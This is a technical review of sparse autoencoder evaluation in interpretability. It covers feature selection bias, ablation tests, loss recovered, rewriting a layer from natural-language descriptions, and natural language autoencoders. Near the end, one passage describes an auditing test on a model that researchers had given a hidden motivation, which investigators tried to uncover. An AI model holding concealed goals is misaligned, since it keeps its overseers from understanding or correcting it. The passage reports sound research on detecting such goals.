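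The editing test has a similar weakness as evidence about single features. It learns which feature values to copy and can use many at once, so a set of features might carry the right information together even if none corresponds to a concept. Korznikov and colleagues answer that researchers label and change features one at a time, so a dictionary whose features work only in combination would not support these uses. They also tested classifiers that combine five features, and the gap between the fully trained SAE and the best baseline was 3% to 8%.

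The summary of an earlier version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* states that SAEs "fail to reliably decompose neural network internals". The latest version presents the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method. The evidence fits this narrower conclusion better, because a test is weak for any dictionary if a partly random one can nearly pass it.

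### Recovering features that are known in advance

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 true features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 features and the correct number of active features. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity to the closest dictionary feature was above 0.8. By chance, the closest of 3,200 random directions would typically reach about 0.35.

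When all the true features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest feature activations for each token, recovered 99.9%. The true features could therefore be recovered from the data, but the other designs reconstructed it using different features.

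In a more realistic version, the true features' activation frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 examples to 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7–9%. They found almost exclusively the most frequent ones.

These percentages count every true feature equally, however rare it is. With this range of frequencies, the most frequent 8% of true features produce about 55% of all the activity, and the most frequent 43% produce nearly 99%. A dictionary that missed most of the true features could therefore still describe much of the activity on a typical input.

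Selection bias enters before anyone reads an example because, as Bricken and colleagues suspected, a true feature's chance of entering the dictionary depends strongly on how often it is active. Random sampling from the finished dictionary cannot correct this bias, since the missing features cannot be drawn.

The artificial features were active independently of each other, unlike real ones. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides a larger test with known features that are correlated and form hierarchies, such as animal, dog and poodle. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four designs on it, TopK again did best. With 20 active features allowed, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and 0.32 for BatchTopK. With 100, it rose to 0.83 and 0.49. BatchTopK still found poor matches while explaining 89% of the variance.

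TopK's advantage did not carry over to the language model, where its frozen versions also stayed close to the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's earlier success was due to the simplified data.

### Later tests in 2026

Looking for one matching feature at a time may underestimate what an SAE has found. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) includes a synthetic test in which a true feature could occupy a small subspace instead of a single direction. The SAEs recovered the subspace, but no individual dictionary feature aligned with the true one. In a real model, then, a set of dictionary features could be informative even though the label on each is arbitrary. This does not make up for the failure of some designs to find single directions in Korznikov and colleagues' data.

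Some of the near-ties may also reflect short training. Korznikov and colleagues found that one of their normal SAEs explained 80% of the variance after only 5% of its training, when most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. By the end of training it explained 86%. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar pattern. It compared the directions of SAEs trained from different random seeds, using random dictionaries as the null model. With limited training, reconstruction could appear converged while the similarity between the SAEs was within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries. Longer training made the directions more similar, but the features' activations and effects became consistent across seeds more slowly. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has trained long enough to find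 stable features.

Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests from which Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing measures, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin judged two other measures in the set unfit for use and found that the rest were noisier, and worse at telling SAEs apart, than researchers had assumed. Noisy tests make ties more likely even when one SAE is better. Such noise weakens any conclusion that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones, but it also weakens earlier claims based on good scores in the same tests.

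A similar bias towards frequent features appears in real activations. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether features active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. In their smallest dictionary, features active on at least half of all inputs stayed active 99.8% of the time, while those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs did so 65% of the time.

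Chance explains part of this gap. A feature that is active on half of all inputs would survive about half the time even if the paraphrase were replaced by unrelated text, but a rare feature almost never would. Some rare features may also respond to the wording itself, which a paraphrase is meant to change.

Neither point easily explains a result from Huang and colleagues. When they raised the number of features the SAE could use per token from 32 to 128, the reconstruction improved, but the average survival rate of rare features fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Rare features often only just make it into the active set, and a higher limit leaves more of them close to the cut-off, where a small change in wording can push them out. A researcher who chose the SAE with the best reconstruction would therefore have picked one of the worst for studying rare features.

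## Whether interpretable features matter more to the model

Selection bias distorts estimates of how much features matter to the model only if interpretable features matter more or less than uninterpretable ones. Researchers can test whether they do by removing features of each kind and comparing how much the model's performance drops.

### Measuring importance by ablation

A common measure of a feature's importance is how much the model's loss rises when a researcher ablates it:

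I_j = E[loss with z_j set to 0] − E[loss]

Here z_j is the strength of feature j, and the averages run over all tokens in a large sample of text. Ablation does nothing at tokens where the feature is inactive, so importance depends heavily on how often the feature is active. Suppose ablation adds 0.2 to the loss each time a feature is active. The feature's importance is then 0.002 if it is active on 1% of tokens, and 0.00002 if it is active on 0.01%.

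A feature's importance also depends on how strongly it is active, because ablation subtracts z_j d_j from the activation. For small changes, this alters the loss by about −z_j (g · d_j), where the gradient g is a vector of the loss's sensitivity to each number in the activation. Doubling z_j therefore roughly doubles the effect.

Firing frequency can create a gap in importance that has nothing to do with meaning. Consider a hypothetical dictionary in which the interpretable and uninterpretable features in each row are equally important:

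| | Features | Share interpretable | Average importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often active | 1,000 | 80% | 10 |
| Rarely active | 1,000 | 40% | 1 |

The interpretable features have an average importance of 7, and the others 3.25. The average for the whole dictionary is 5.5, so anyone who studies only the interpretable features will overestimate it. This bias comes entirely from frequency. To learn whether interpretability itself is associated with importance, researchers have to compare interpretable features with others that are active about as often and as strongly.

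Researchers also have to choose a value to replace the feature's own. Zero is a natural choice for most SAE features because they are inactive on most tokens. A feature that is active on 97% of tokens is rarely zero, so setting it to its average may be a fairer test. The choice can change the results. In one set of image networks, Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average did more damage than setting them to zero.

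### Selective neurons in image networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether neurons that respond mainly to one class of image matter more than neurons with a confusing mixture of responses. They measured selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8, and one that averages 5 on every class has a selectivity of 0.

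They then ablated units one at a time in three networks. A unit is a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, a set of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer network trained on the larger ImageNet, ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating the others.

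Selectivity rises with depth, and ablations did more damage in early layers, so selectivity and importance could be negatively correlated across the whole network even without a negative correlation within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues examined each layer separately, they found most of the negative relationship in the early layers and none in the later ones. Their study is therefore good evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, but weaker evidence that selective units are generally less important.

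Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected that overall accuracy hides what selective units do. They studied an AlexNet image network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Ablating a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Ablating a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. With 365 equally common classes, a 23-point drop on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

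In the same layer as the bed unit, more than half of the units each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed. With 365 classes, a unit's largest drop will usually be above zero by chance, but chance does not explain why the classes with the largest drops matched the images that activated the unit.

Zhou and colleagues also confirmed that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but found that it did more damage to the worst-hit class. They saw the same pattern, though more weakly for the worst-hit class, when they measured how well each unit matched one of 1,198 visual concepts that people had marked in the images. That measure is closer to interpretability than class selectivity is, since a unit that detects curves is easy to describe but may respond to many classes. Whether interpretable units matter more can therefore depend on whether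 researchers measure the average damage across classes or the damage to the worst-hit class. Similarly, a DNA feature in a language model could have almost no effect on the average loss but be essential for predicting DNA.

### The limits of deleting one neuron at a time

Ablating one neuron can also fail to reveal a property that the network depends on. If two neurons both detect beds and either is enough, ablating one does no harm, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need to detect beds. Zhou and colleagues therefore also ablated units in groups, at each step adding the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units had a negligible effect. Leavitt and Morcos, in their review of this debate, describe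 another study in which the results of single ablations agreed with the findings of Morcos and colleagues, but removing many units together suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial.

Another limit is that the network learned its task with the neuron in place. Ablation shows what happens when a finished network loses the neuron, but not whether the network needed to develop such neurons at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing the training. They minimised

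classification loss − α × average selectivity

so a negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them.

In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, discouraging selectivity with α at −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Selectivity could fall to 0.12 before the accuracy gain disappeared. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting, and with α at 5 the Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy fell to about 25%.

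Training could lower the penalty by moving selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, although they changed little in the last two convolutional layers. So the training had mostly reduced selectivity, not just moved it to combinations.

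This is strong evidence that image networks can work well without much class selectivity. But an ordinary network may still use its selective neurons, because a network trained under the penalty can learn a different way to do the task. Studying selection bias requires knowing what the features in an existing model do, and ablation tests this more directly, despite its faults.

### Interpretability and steering

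Another possible use of SAE features is steering a model by increasing a feature's strength. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether more interpretable SAEs are better for this. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They then compared each SAE's automated interpretability score with how well 100 of its features steered the model.

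For steering, a language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the feature's concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the score zero.

Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs.

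Some of this association comes from sparsity. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar sparsity, the average correlation fell to 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 features active per token, but −0.22 among those with about 520.

The scoring may also favour a positive correlation between how interpretable a feature is and how much it matters to the model. A feature scores well on steering only if the output expresses the concept in its description, so a feature with a wrong description will score badly even if its effect is strong and consistent.

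To find the features that steer best, Wang and colleagues next increased each feature's strength and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. They then selected from the features with the largest changes in either direction. Average steering scores more than doubled, from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen 2.5 3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma 2 9B. The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain from this selection was −0.069, which is indistinguishable from zero.

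Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears among the best steering features. But their result shows only that interpretability doesn't predict how much selecting those features improves an SAE's steering score. Suppose selection raises a highly interpretable SAE from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.20. Both gain 100%, but the more interpretable SAE is still twice as good at steering.

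The study also compares whole SAEs, so it can't show whether the interpretable features within one SAE steer better than the rest. A feature may also steer well without being important to the model. The model may respond strongly when a researcher sets the feature to several times its normal strength, but barely change when the researcher removes it.

### Features that matter for a chosen task

The best-known evidence that important features are more interpretable comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They looked for the features that cause particular behaviors in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The two tasks were choosing the right verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like" and telling professors from nurses using short biographies.

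To measure a feature's effect on the choice of verb form, they run the model on an input such as "The teacher", give the feature the value it has for "The teachers", and record how much the probability of "are" relative to "is" changes. This change is the feature's indirect effect. When there is no natural second input, as with the biographies, they set the feature to zero. Testing every feature this way would take too long, so they estimate the effects from gradients.

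Crowdworkers then rated random features and the 30 features with the largest estimated effects on each task. They did the same for neurons, and the average ratings out of 100 were:

| | Random | Verb task | Biography task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 52.8 | 62.3 | 81.5 |
| Neurons | 32.6 | 30.2 | 36.0 |

With only 30 features per task, the 9.5-point gap for verbs could be due to chance. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average of 30 features has a standard error of about 5.5 points, more than half the gap. The gap of nearly 29 points for biographies is much harder to explain by chance.

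The display shown to raters may have contributed to the gap. It included the text that activated each feature and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers ablated the feature. A feature with a large effect could produce a clearer list of tokens, making it easier for raters to find a meaning. The selected features may also be active more often or more strongly than the random ones, since the comparison did not match the two groups on frequency or strength.

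The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. People know that nursing and women's names are relevant to the biographies, so many of the features that matter for this task respond to things people can easily name. Selecting features by their effect on the task therefore partly selects for familiar concepts. The features that matter most to the model in general may be much harder to describe.

The neurons came from the same tasks, but their ratings barely differed from those of random neurons, so a familiar task does not make every important unit look interpretable. However, a polysemantic neuron can matter for the biographies and still get a low rating because it responds to many unrelated things. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out an effect of task choice on the ratings of SAE features.

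The difference between the two tasks suggests such an effect. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described a feature by topic, such as politics, and missed grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. That would lower the ratings for the verb task, where grammar matters most. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have found the grammatical features even harder to interpret.

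A fairer test would use tasks that nobody picked for being easy to understand. Marks and colleagues built a method that finds behaviours automatically by grouping pieces of text on which the model's internal activity is similar. Rating the important features for a random sample of these groups would remove much of the problem, but it would still leave out most of the dictionary. Each of their SAEs has 32,768 features, so the top 30 could all be interpretable even if the typical interpretable feature mattered no more than any other.

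*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trained some SAEs on GPT-2 to preserve what the rest of the model does with an activation, and compared them with SAEs trained only to reconstruct the activation. If the features that matter to the model were usually harder to interpret, the SAEs trained for function should have had lower interpretability scores. On about 200 random features from each dictionary, the scores did not differ when the SAEs had similar numbers of active features. When the SAEs preserved the model's predictions about equally well, those trained for function scored higher in two of the three layers tested. This is evidence that important features are not usually harder to interpret, but it compares whole dictionaries rather than features within one.

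### A partly matched test of single features

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), Liu and Deng come closer to a matched comparison. They classify features using only the weights of the SAE and the language model. A feature counts as "semantic" if the tokens it promotes most are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. One example promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma models meet both criteria. This is a reasonable test of whether a feature's effect on the output has a simple meaning, but it doesn't test whether a description can predict when the feature is active.

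One experiment paired up to 100 semantic features from each of eight layers in Gemma 2 9B and eight in Llama 3.1 8B with non-semantic features. The two features in each pair came from the same layer, were active on the same token, and had direction vectors of nearly the same length. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, ablating the semantic feature changed the score of its own top token more than ablating its partner did.

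That measure strongly favours the semantic feature, because nobody would expect its partner to affect the same token. Liu and Deng use a fairer measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for the change in the whole distribution of next-token predictions. The median change was 0.02 to 0.38 for semantic features and 0.0001 to 0.005 for their partners. In layer 20 of Gemma, for example, it was about 115 times as large for the semantic features.

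The researchers did not match the pairs on activation size, however, and this could account for much of the gap. They tested each pair on a text that activates the semantic feature especially strongly, at the token where its activation peaks, while the partner only had to be active there. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so a semantic feature 11 times as active as its partner could produce a ratio of about 115 with no other difference between them.

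The test also measures only the prediction of the token immediately after the one where both features are active, so it misses features that work by helping the model find information later in the text. Liu and Deng provide evidence that this matters. They used the weights to estimate how strongly each feature affects the next layer's attention, which moves information between tokens. In most layers of the Gemma models, the estimated effects were larger for non-semantic features than for semantic ones. The same was true in later layers of Llama, but in its early layers, features that recognise particular input tokens could have the larger effects.

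These estimates are based on weights and don't show how much the model's loss would rise without the features. They suggest that semantic and non-semantic features often have different functions. If so, a test of only one function will favour the group that performs it.

### What a decisive comparison would need

A decisive comparison would start with a random sample from the whole dictionary, including rare features. Raters or a language model that had not seen the effects of ablation would score the features' descriptions on new text. Researchers would then pair interpretable features with uninterpretable ones from the same layer that have similar firing frequencies and values of z_j‖d_j‖, the size of the change that ablation makes.

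To test whether interpretable features matter more to the model, researchers would ablate each feature wherever it is active in ordinary text, not just in its strongest example. Because a feature can matter in different ways, they would measure the rise in loss averaged over all text, the rise on the kinds of text where the feature is active, and the effect on later tokens.

Matching features on average activation would not guarantee that they matter equally to the model. Guo and colleagues split a feature's estimated effect into a part due to its average activation and a part due to whether it is more active where the model is more sensitive to it. When they set features to zero, the second part was larger than the first in 17% to 52% of their estimates, depending on the model. Two features with the same average activation can therefore have very different effects, and the comparison has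 to detect this difference.

Researchers can use gradients to help screen a large dictionary, but gradients don't replace ablation. Guo and colleagues found that gradient estimates predicted the direction of an ablation's effect far more often than did estimates from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. But Marks and colleagues found that the simplest gradient method underestimates effects in some early parts of the model.

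Researchers would also need to ablate features in groups to deal with redundancy, for instance by comparing 100 interpretable features with their 100 matched partners. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) proposes a related test, which removes the uninterpretable features, then the highly interpretable ones, and checks how well the model can still do a task. The groups must be matched the same way as the pairs, or the larger or more active group will appear more important.

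Researchers should state in advance what result would count against their hypothesis. Leavitt and Morcos suggest predicting that, on inputs containing what a neuron detects, the damage from ablating it will be proportional to its selectivity. For SAE features, the equivalent prediction is that damage rises with the interpretability score among features matched on frequency and strength. If the average difference in damage within matched pairs is a tenth of the standard deviation of those differences, a study needs about 785 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. It may need many more if a few features have very large effects.

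## How much of the model's behaviour interpretable features explain

The interpretable features together may explain little of a model's behaviour, even if a typical one matters as much as any other feature. There may be too few of them, or the model may depend on something the dictionary doesn't contain. Researchers can test this by running the model with only its interpretable features and measuring how much of its performance remains.

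### Loss recovered and coverage

To judge a whole dictionary, researchers usually replace a layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction and let the rest of the model run as normal. They then calculate

loss recovered = (L_deleted − L_replaced) / (L_deleted − L_intact)

L_intact is the loss of the unmodified model, L_deleted is the loss with the layer's output deleted, and L_replaced is the loss with that output replaced by its reconstruction. According to *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a perfect reconstruction scores 100% and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

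Coverage uses the same formula but only some of the features. Researchers choose a minimum interpretability score, set every feature below it to zero, and rebuild the activation from the rest. They then do the same with an equally large random set of features, matched on firing frequency. In this invented example, half of the features pass the threshold:

| What the rest of the model receives | Loss | Loss recovered |
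|---|---|---|
| The original activation | 3.0 | 100% |
| The full dictionary's reconstruction | 3.1 | 80% |
| A random half of the features | 3.28 | 44% |
| The interpretable half | 3.3 | 40% |
| Nothing (layer deleted) | 3.5 | 0% |

The interpretable features recover 40% of what the layer contributes, half as much as the full dictionary. A random half of the dictionary recovers 44%, so being interpretable is no advantage here. Researchers would need to draw several random halves to find out whether the difference is more than chance. They should also try several interpretability thresholds, because a stricter one leaves fewer features and so usually lowers the percentage recovered.

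Matching on firing frequency alone may not be enough. EleutherAI, a research group, tested a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, in which around 50 are active at a time. Keeping only the most strongly active fifth of the active features on each token changed the model's predictions by the same order of magnitude as using the full dictionary. When the researchers chose among the active features at random, they had to keep most of them to do as well. If interpretable features tend to be more strongly active than others, they could have high coverage for that reason alone.

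### Keeping a set or removing it

Researchers can also do the opposite and remove only the interpretable features, which may give a very different answer. Suppose the interpretable and uninterpretable halves of the dictionary carry the same information, and either half alone brings the loss to 3.15. Keeping only the interpretable half then recovers 70%. But removing it lowers the loss recovered only from 80% to 70%, because the remaining half carries the same information.

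The reverse happens if the two halves work only in combination. If each recovers 10% alone, keeping only the interpretable half makes it seem hardly to matter, while removing it lowers recovery by 70 points. The two tests agree only if the contributions of the halves add up.

Coverage is how much of the behaviour someone can explain if they understand only the interpretable features. It is tested by keeping only those features, which shows whether they are enough to reproduce the behaviour. Removing them instead tests whether the model can produce the behaviour without them.

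Researchers can also choose whether to adjust the remaining features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* built SAEs from selected features and then trained them briefly. SAEs built from the features most likely to reappear in other training runs explained nearly as much variance as the original SAE, while SAEs built from the least likely features did much worse. Researchers could do the same with interpretable features, but the extra training could change when a feature is active, so they would have to test its description again.

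### What counts as deleting the layer

The result also depends on what researchers replace the deleted layer with. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the average activation because zeros can push the network into states it never normally enters, which makes the deletion look more harmful than it is. *SharedSAE* (2026) also uses the average.

Suppose that in the invented example, replacing the layer's output with its average gives a loss of 3.3 instead of 3.5. The full dictionary then recovers 67%, the random half 7% and the interpretable half nothing. The interpretable features haven't changed, but by this measure they do no better than a constant.

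The average activation can affect a coverage test even if nobody uses it deliberately, because the decoder still outputs its offset b when every feature is set to zero, and b may be close to that average. If b alone brings the loss to 3.3, the 40% is due to b, not the interpretable features. Researchers should therefore report the result for b alone.

The effect is largest in the residual stream, where deletion destroys nearly everything the model has computed so far. If deletion raised the loss in the example to 10, the full dictionary would recover 99% and the interpretable half 96%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that an SAE with 16 million features recovered 98.2% of the loss in GPT-4, measured against setting the activations to zero. Yet with the SAE in place, the model's loss was about what would be expected from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's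 compute. The paper recommends reporting this compute figure because it is easier to interpret.

Loss recovered also depends only on the probability of the correct next token. A reconstruction could leave that probability at 10%, completely rearrange the other 90%, and still get a perfect score. *SharedSAE* and *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* therefore also report the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions when using the reconstruction.

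### Why the usual figure is not coverage

The best-known figure for loss recovered comes from Bricken and colleagues. In their one-layer model, the main dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79% of the loss, relative to a baseline that replaces the layer's activations with zeros. A dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. These percentages include every feature, whether or not anyone can interpret it, so they don't measure how much of the layer people can now understand. If interpretable features accounted for half of the main dictionary's recovery, they would recover about 40% of the loss.

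Bricken and colleagues give the 79% figure when discussing the question they are "least able to answer", and warn against reading too much into it. They don't think all of their features are cleanly interpretable, and some may be polysemantic when weakly active. Their experiments on individual features, such as the one for Arabic script, lead them to believe that the 79% measures something real, but those experiments don't show how much of it comes from interpretable features.

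They also expect a long tail of features that each add very little to the total. The larger dictionary has 32 times as many features as the main one but recovers only 15.5 percentage points more of the loss. As with single features, an average loss also hides failures on rare kinds of text. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens. If a reconstruction lost everything the layer contributes on those tokens, and this raised the loss there by 3, the average loss would rise by only 0.004. In the invented example, that would lower the loss recovered by less than one percentage point.

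### What the reconstruction error leaves out

The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the dictionary missed. It has no features to label, so neither a random sample of features nor a list of the uninterpretable ones can include it.

The SAE's reconstruction error could be mostly noise, or it could contain variables that the model uses. Rare variables are likely candidates, because SAEs missed many rare true features in synthetic data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* examines how much of the error a linear formula can predict, which is one way to look for structure in it.

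A reconstruction can explain most of the variance in an activation without recovering much of the loss. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and the model's prediction depends only on the second. A reconstruction that gets the first number exactly right and always replaces the second with its average explains 99% of the variance but recovers none of the loss.

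### Rewriting a layer from descriptions

Coverage uses the real activations of the interpretable features, so it tests the features and not their descriptions. Bricken and colleagues suggested a stricter test, in which researchers replace the activations with values predicted from the descriptions. They estimated that doing this for 100,000 features on one 4,096-token text would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices.

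Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, ran this test on one layer of Pythia-160M. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time, to imitate the layer's MLP. Even with its real activations, the transcoder raised the model's loss to that of a Pythia model trained on only 25% of the data. Rewriting every layer would therefore probably have made the model unusable, so they rewrote only one.

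They first had a language model write a one-sentence description of every feature. A second model, Llama 3 8B, then used each description to predict how active the feature should be on the last token of a text. Covering all 32,768 features on 10,000 texts took about 327 million predictions. For each text, they kept the 32 highest predicted activations, passed them through the transcoder's decoder, and had Pythia predict the next token.

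The raw ratings were far too high, so the researchers adjusted them to match how often and how strongly each feature actually activates. For example, if a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens but Llama gives it a positive rating on 20%, the adjustment keeps only the highest ratings and sets the rest to zero.

When every activation was predicted from descriptions, Pythia's loss was close to that of a version trained on 10–15% of the data. Setting the MLP's output to zero raised the loss by about as much, so a simulator that ignored the descriptions and predicted that no feature was ever active would have done almost as well. Without the adjustment, the loss was much higher, comparable to that of a barely trained model. Paulo and Belrose got similar results with an SAE on the residual stream.

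The researchers also replaced only part of the transcoder's activations and kept the real values for the rest. Replacing the features with the highest detection scores did less damage than replacing random ones, and replacing random ones was worse than using zeros. This suggests the scores measure something useful. But they did not match the two groups on firing frequency or strength, so the highest-scoring features may just be less active.

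### The arithmetic of false positives

Paulo and Belrose attribute the failure mainly to descriptions that fit too many texts. For each token, only 32 features should be active and roughly 32,700 should be inactive. A simulator that correctly recognised 99% of the inactive features would still wrongly activate about 320. Even if it also found all 32 active features, fewer than one in ten of the features it activated would be correct. It would need to recognise about 99.9% of inactive features to reduce the false positives to 32. The actual figure was around 80%, which implies more than 6,500 false positives per token. The adjustment removes most of these, but also many features that should be active.

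A standard detection test can hide this problem because it often contains equal numbers of active and inactive examples. Suppose a description correctly identifies 90% of the active examples and 80% of the inactive ones. Its test accuracy is 85%, which looks good. But if the feature is active on one token in 1,000, only about one in 220 of the tokens the description picks out in ordinary text will activate it.

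EleutherAI's experiment on Gemma 2 9B found the same imbalance. The simulator correctly identified 90% of inactive features, but that still left about 13,000 false positives, compared with only around 50 active features. Counting only predictions made with more than 99.9% confidence left about 170 features, but these almost never included an active one. The simulator also identified only 42% of the active features, and its predictions of how strongly they were active had correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual values.

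### Unreadable features or imprecise descriptions

A rewritten layer can perform badly because its features have no simple meaning or because their descriptions are not good enough. Several results suggest that the descriptions are the problem. In an appendix, Paulo and Belrose adjusted the predictions using the real activations on the test texts, and the rewritten layer then did better than zeros. This adjustment gives the simulator information it wouldn't normally have, but they expect a larger sample of other texts to help in the same way. In EleutherAI's experiment, giving the simulator each description's score raised the share of active features it identified from 42% to nearly 60%. A much larger simulator raised it only to 44%, so the simulator's size was probably not the main problem.

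One-sentence descriptions may also fail to separate similar features. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. If many of them have descriptions like "*the* in formal writing", a simulator will activate dozens of them when only one or two should be active. Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the explainer pairs of similar features so that it can describe how they differ.

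Better descriptions might have to be long. If each feature needs a page of exceptions, a complete set of descriptions might reproduce the layer without helping anyone understand it. Researchers could test this by gradually allowing longer descriptions. If the loss recovered rises quickly and levels off near the full transcoder's score, the original descriptions were merely imprecise. If it rises only as the descriptions turn into long lists of examples, many of the features probably have no simple meaning.

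The experiment is therefore strong evidence that current descriptions can't replace the features they describe, but weak evidence that the features are uninterpretable. It is also much harder to pass than a test of one unit at a time, because the mistakes of thousands of descriptions can add up. In Tigges and colleagues' single-unit test, predictions undid 73% of the repairable damage from ablating a neuron.

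### Rebuilding activations from text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes whole activations without using a dictionary, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation similar to the original.

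The two copies first learn from Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. At that stage, the NLA explained about 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raised this to 60–80% for the three Claude models in the study. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, it rose from 38% to 71%. These figures are similar to the 65% or more that Templeton and colleagues reported for their SAEs, although the models and activations differ.

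These figures are shares of variance, not of loss recovered, so they can't be compared with Bricken and colleagues' 79%. One experiment shows that a reconstruction that explains most of the variance may not work in place of the original activation. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the NLA's text suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse" in the text and rebuilt the activation. Replacing the original activation with the rebuilt one did not change the rhyme, though the same procedure worked in a smaller Claude model at a layer known to matter for such plans. The researchers also took the difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and unedited text. Adding this difference to the original activation in Opus 4.6 changed the rhyme about half the time, so the text did capture something the model uses.

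The descriptions that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces can also be false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls this the method's most important limitation and recommends reading the descriptions for their themes and checking any findings with other methods. The descriptions are still useful: in a test with a model that researchers had given a hidden motivation, automated investigators with an NLA but no access to the training data discovered the motivation 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for investigators without an NLA.

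Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction shows only that the verbalizer's text contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it describes what the activation does. A library shelf mark likewise identifies a book without describing its plot. Even a false description could lead to a good reconstruction if the verbalizer always used it for the same kind of activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the text or translating it into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, which is some evidence against a hidden code. They also found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to verify individual claims. These tests make a code based on exact wording unlikely, but they don't rule out one based on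 false claims, because a false claim can survive translation.

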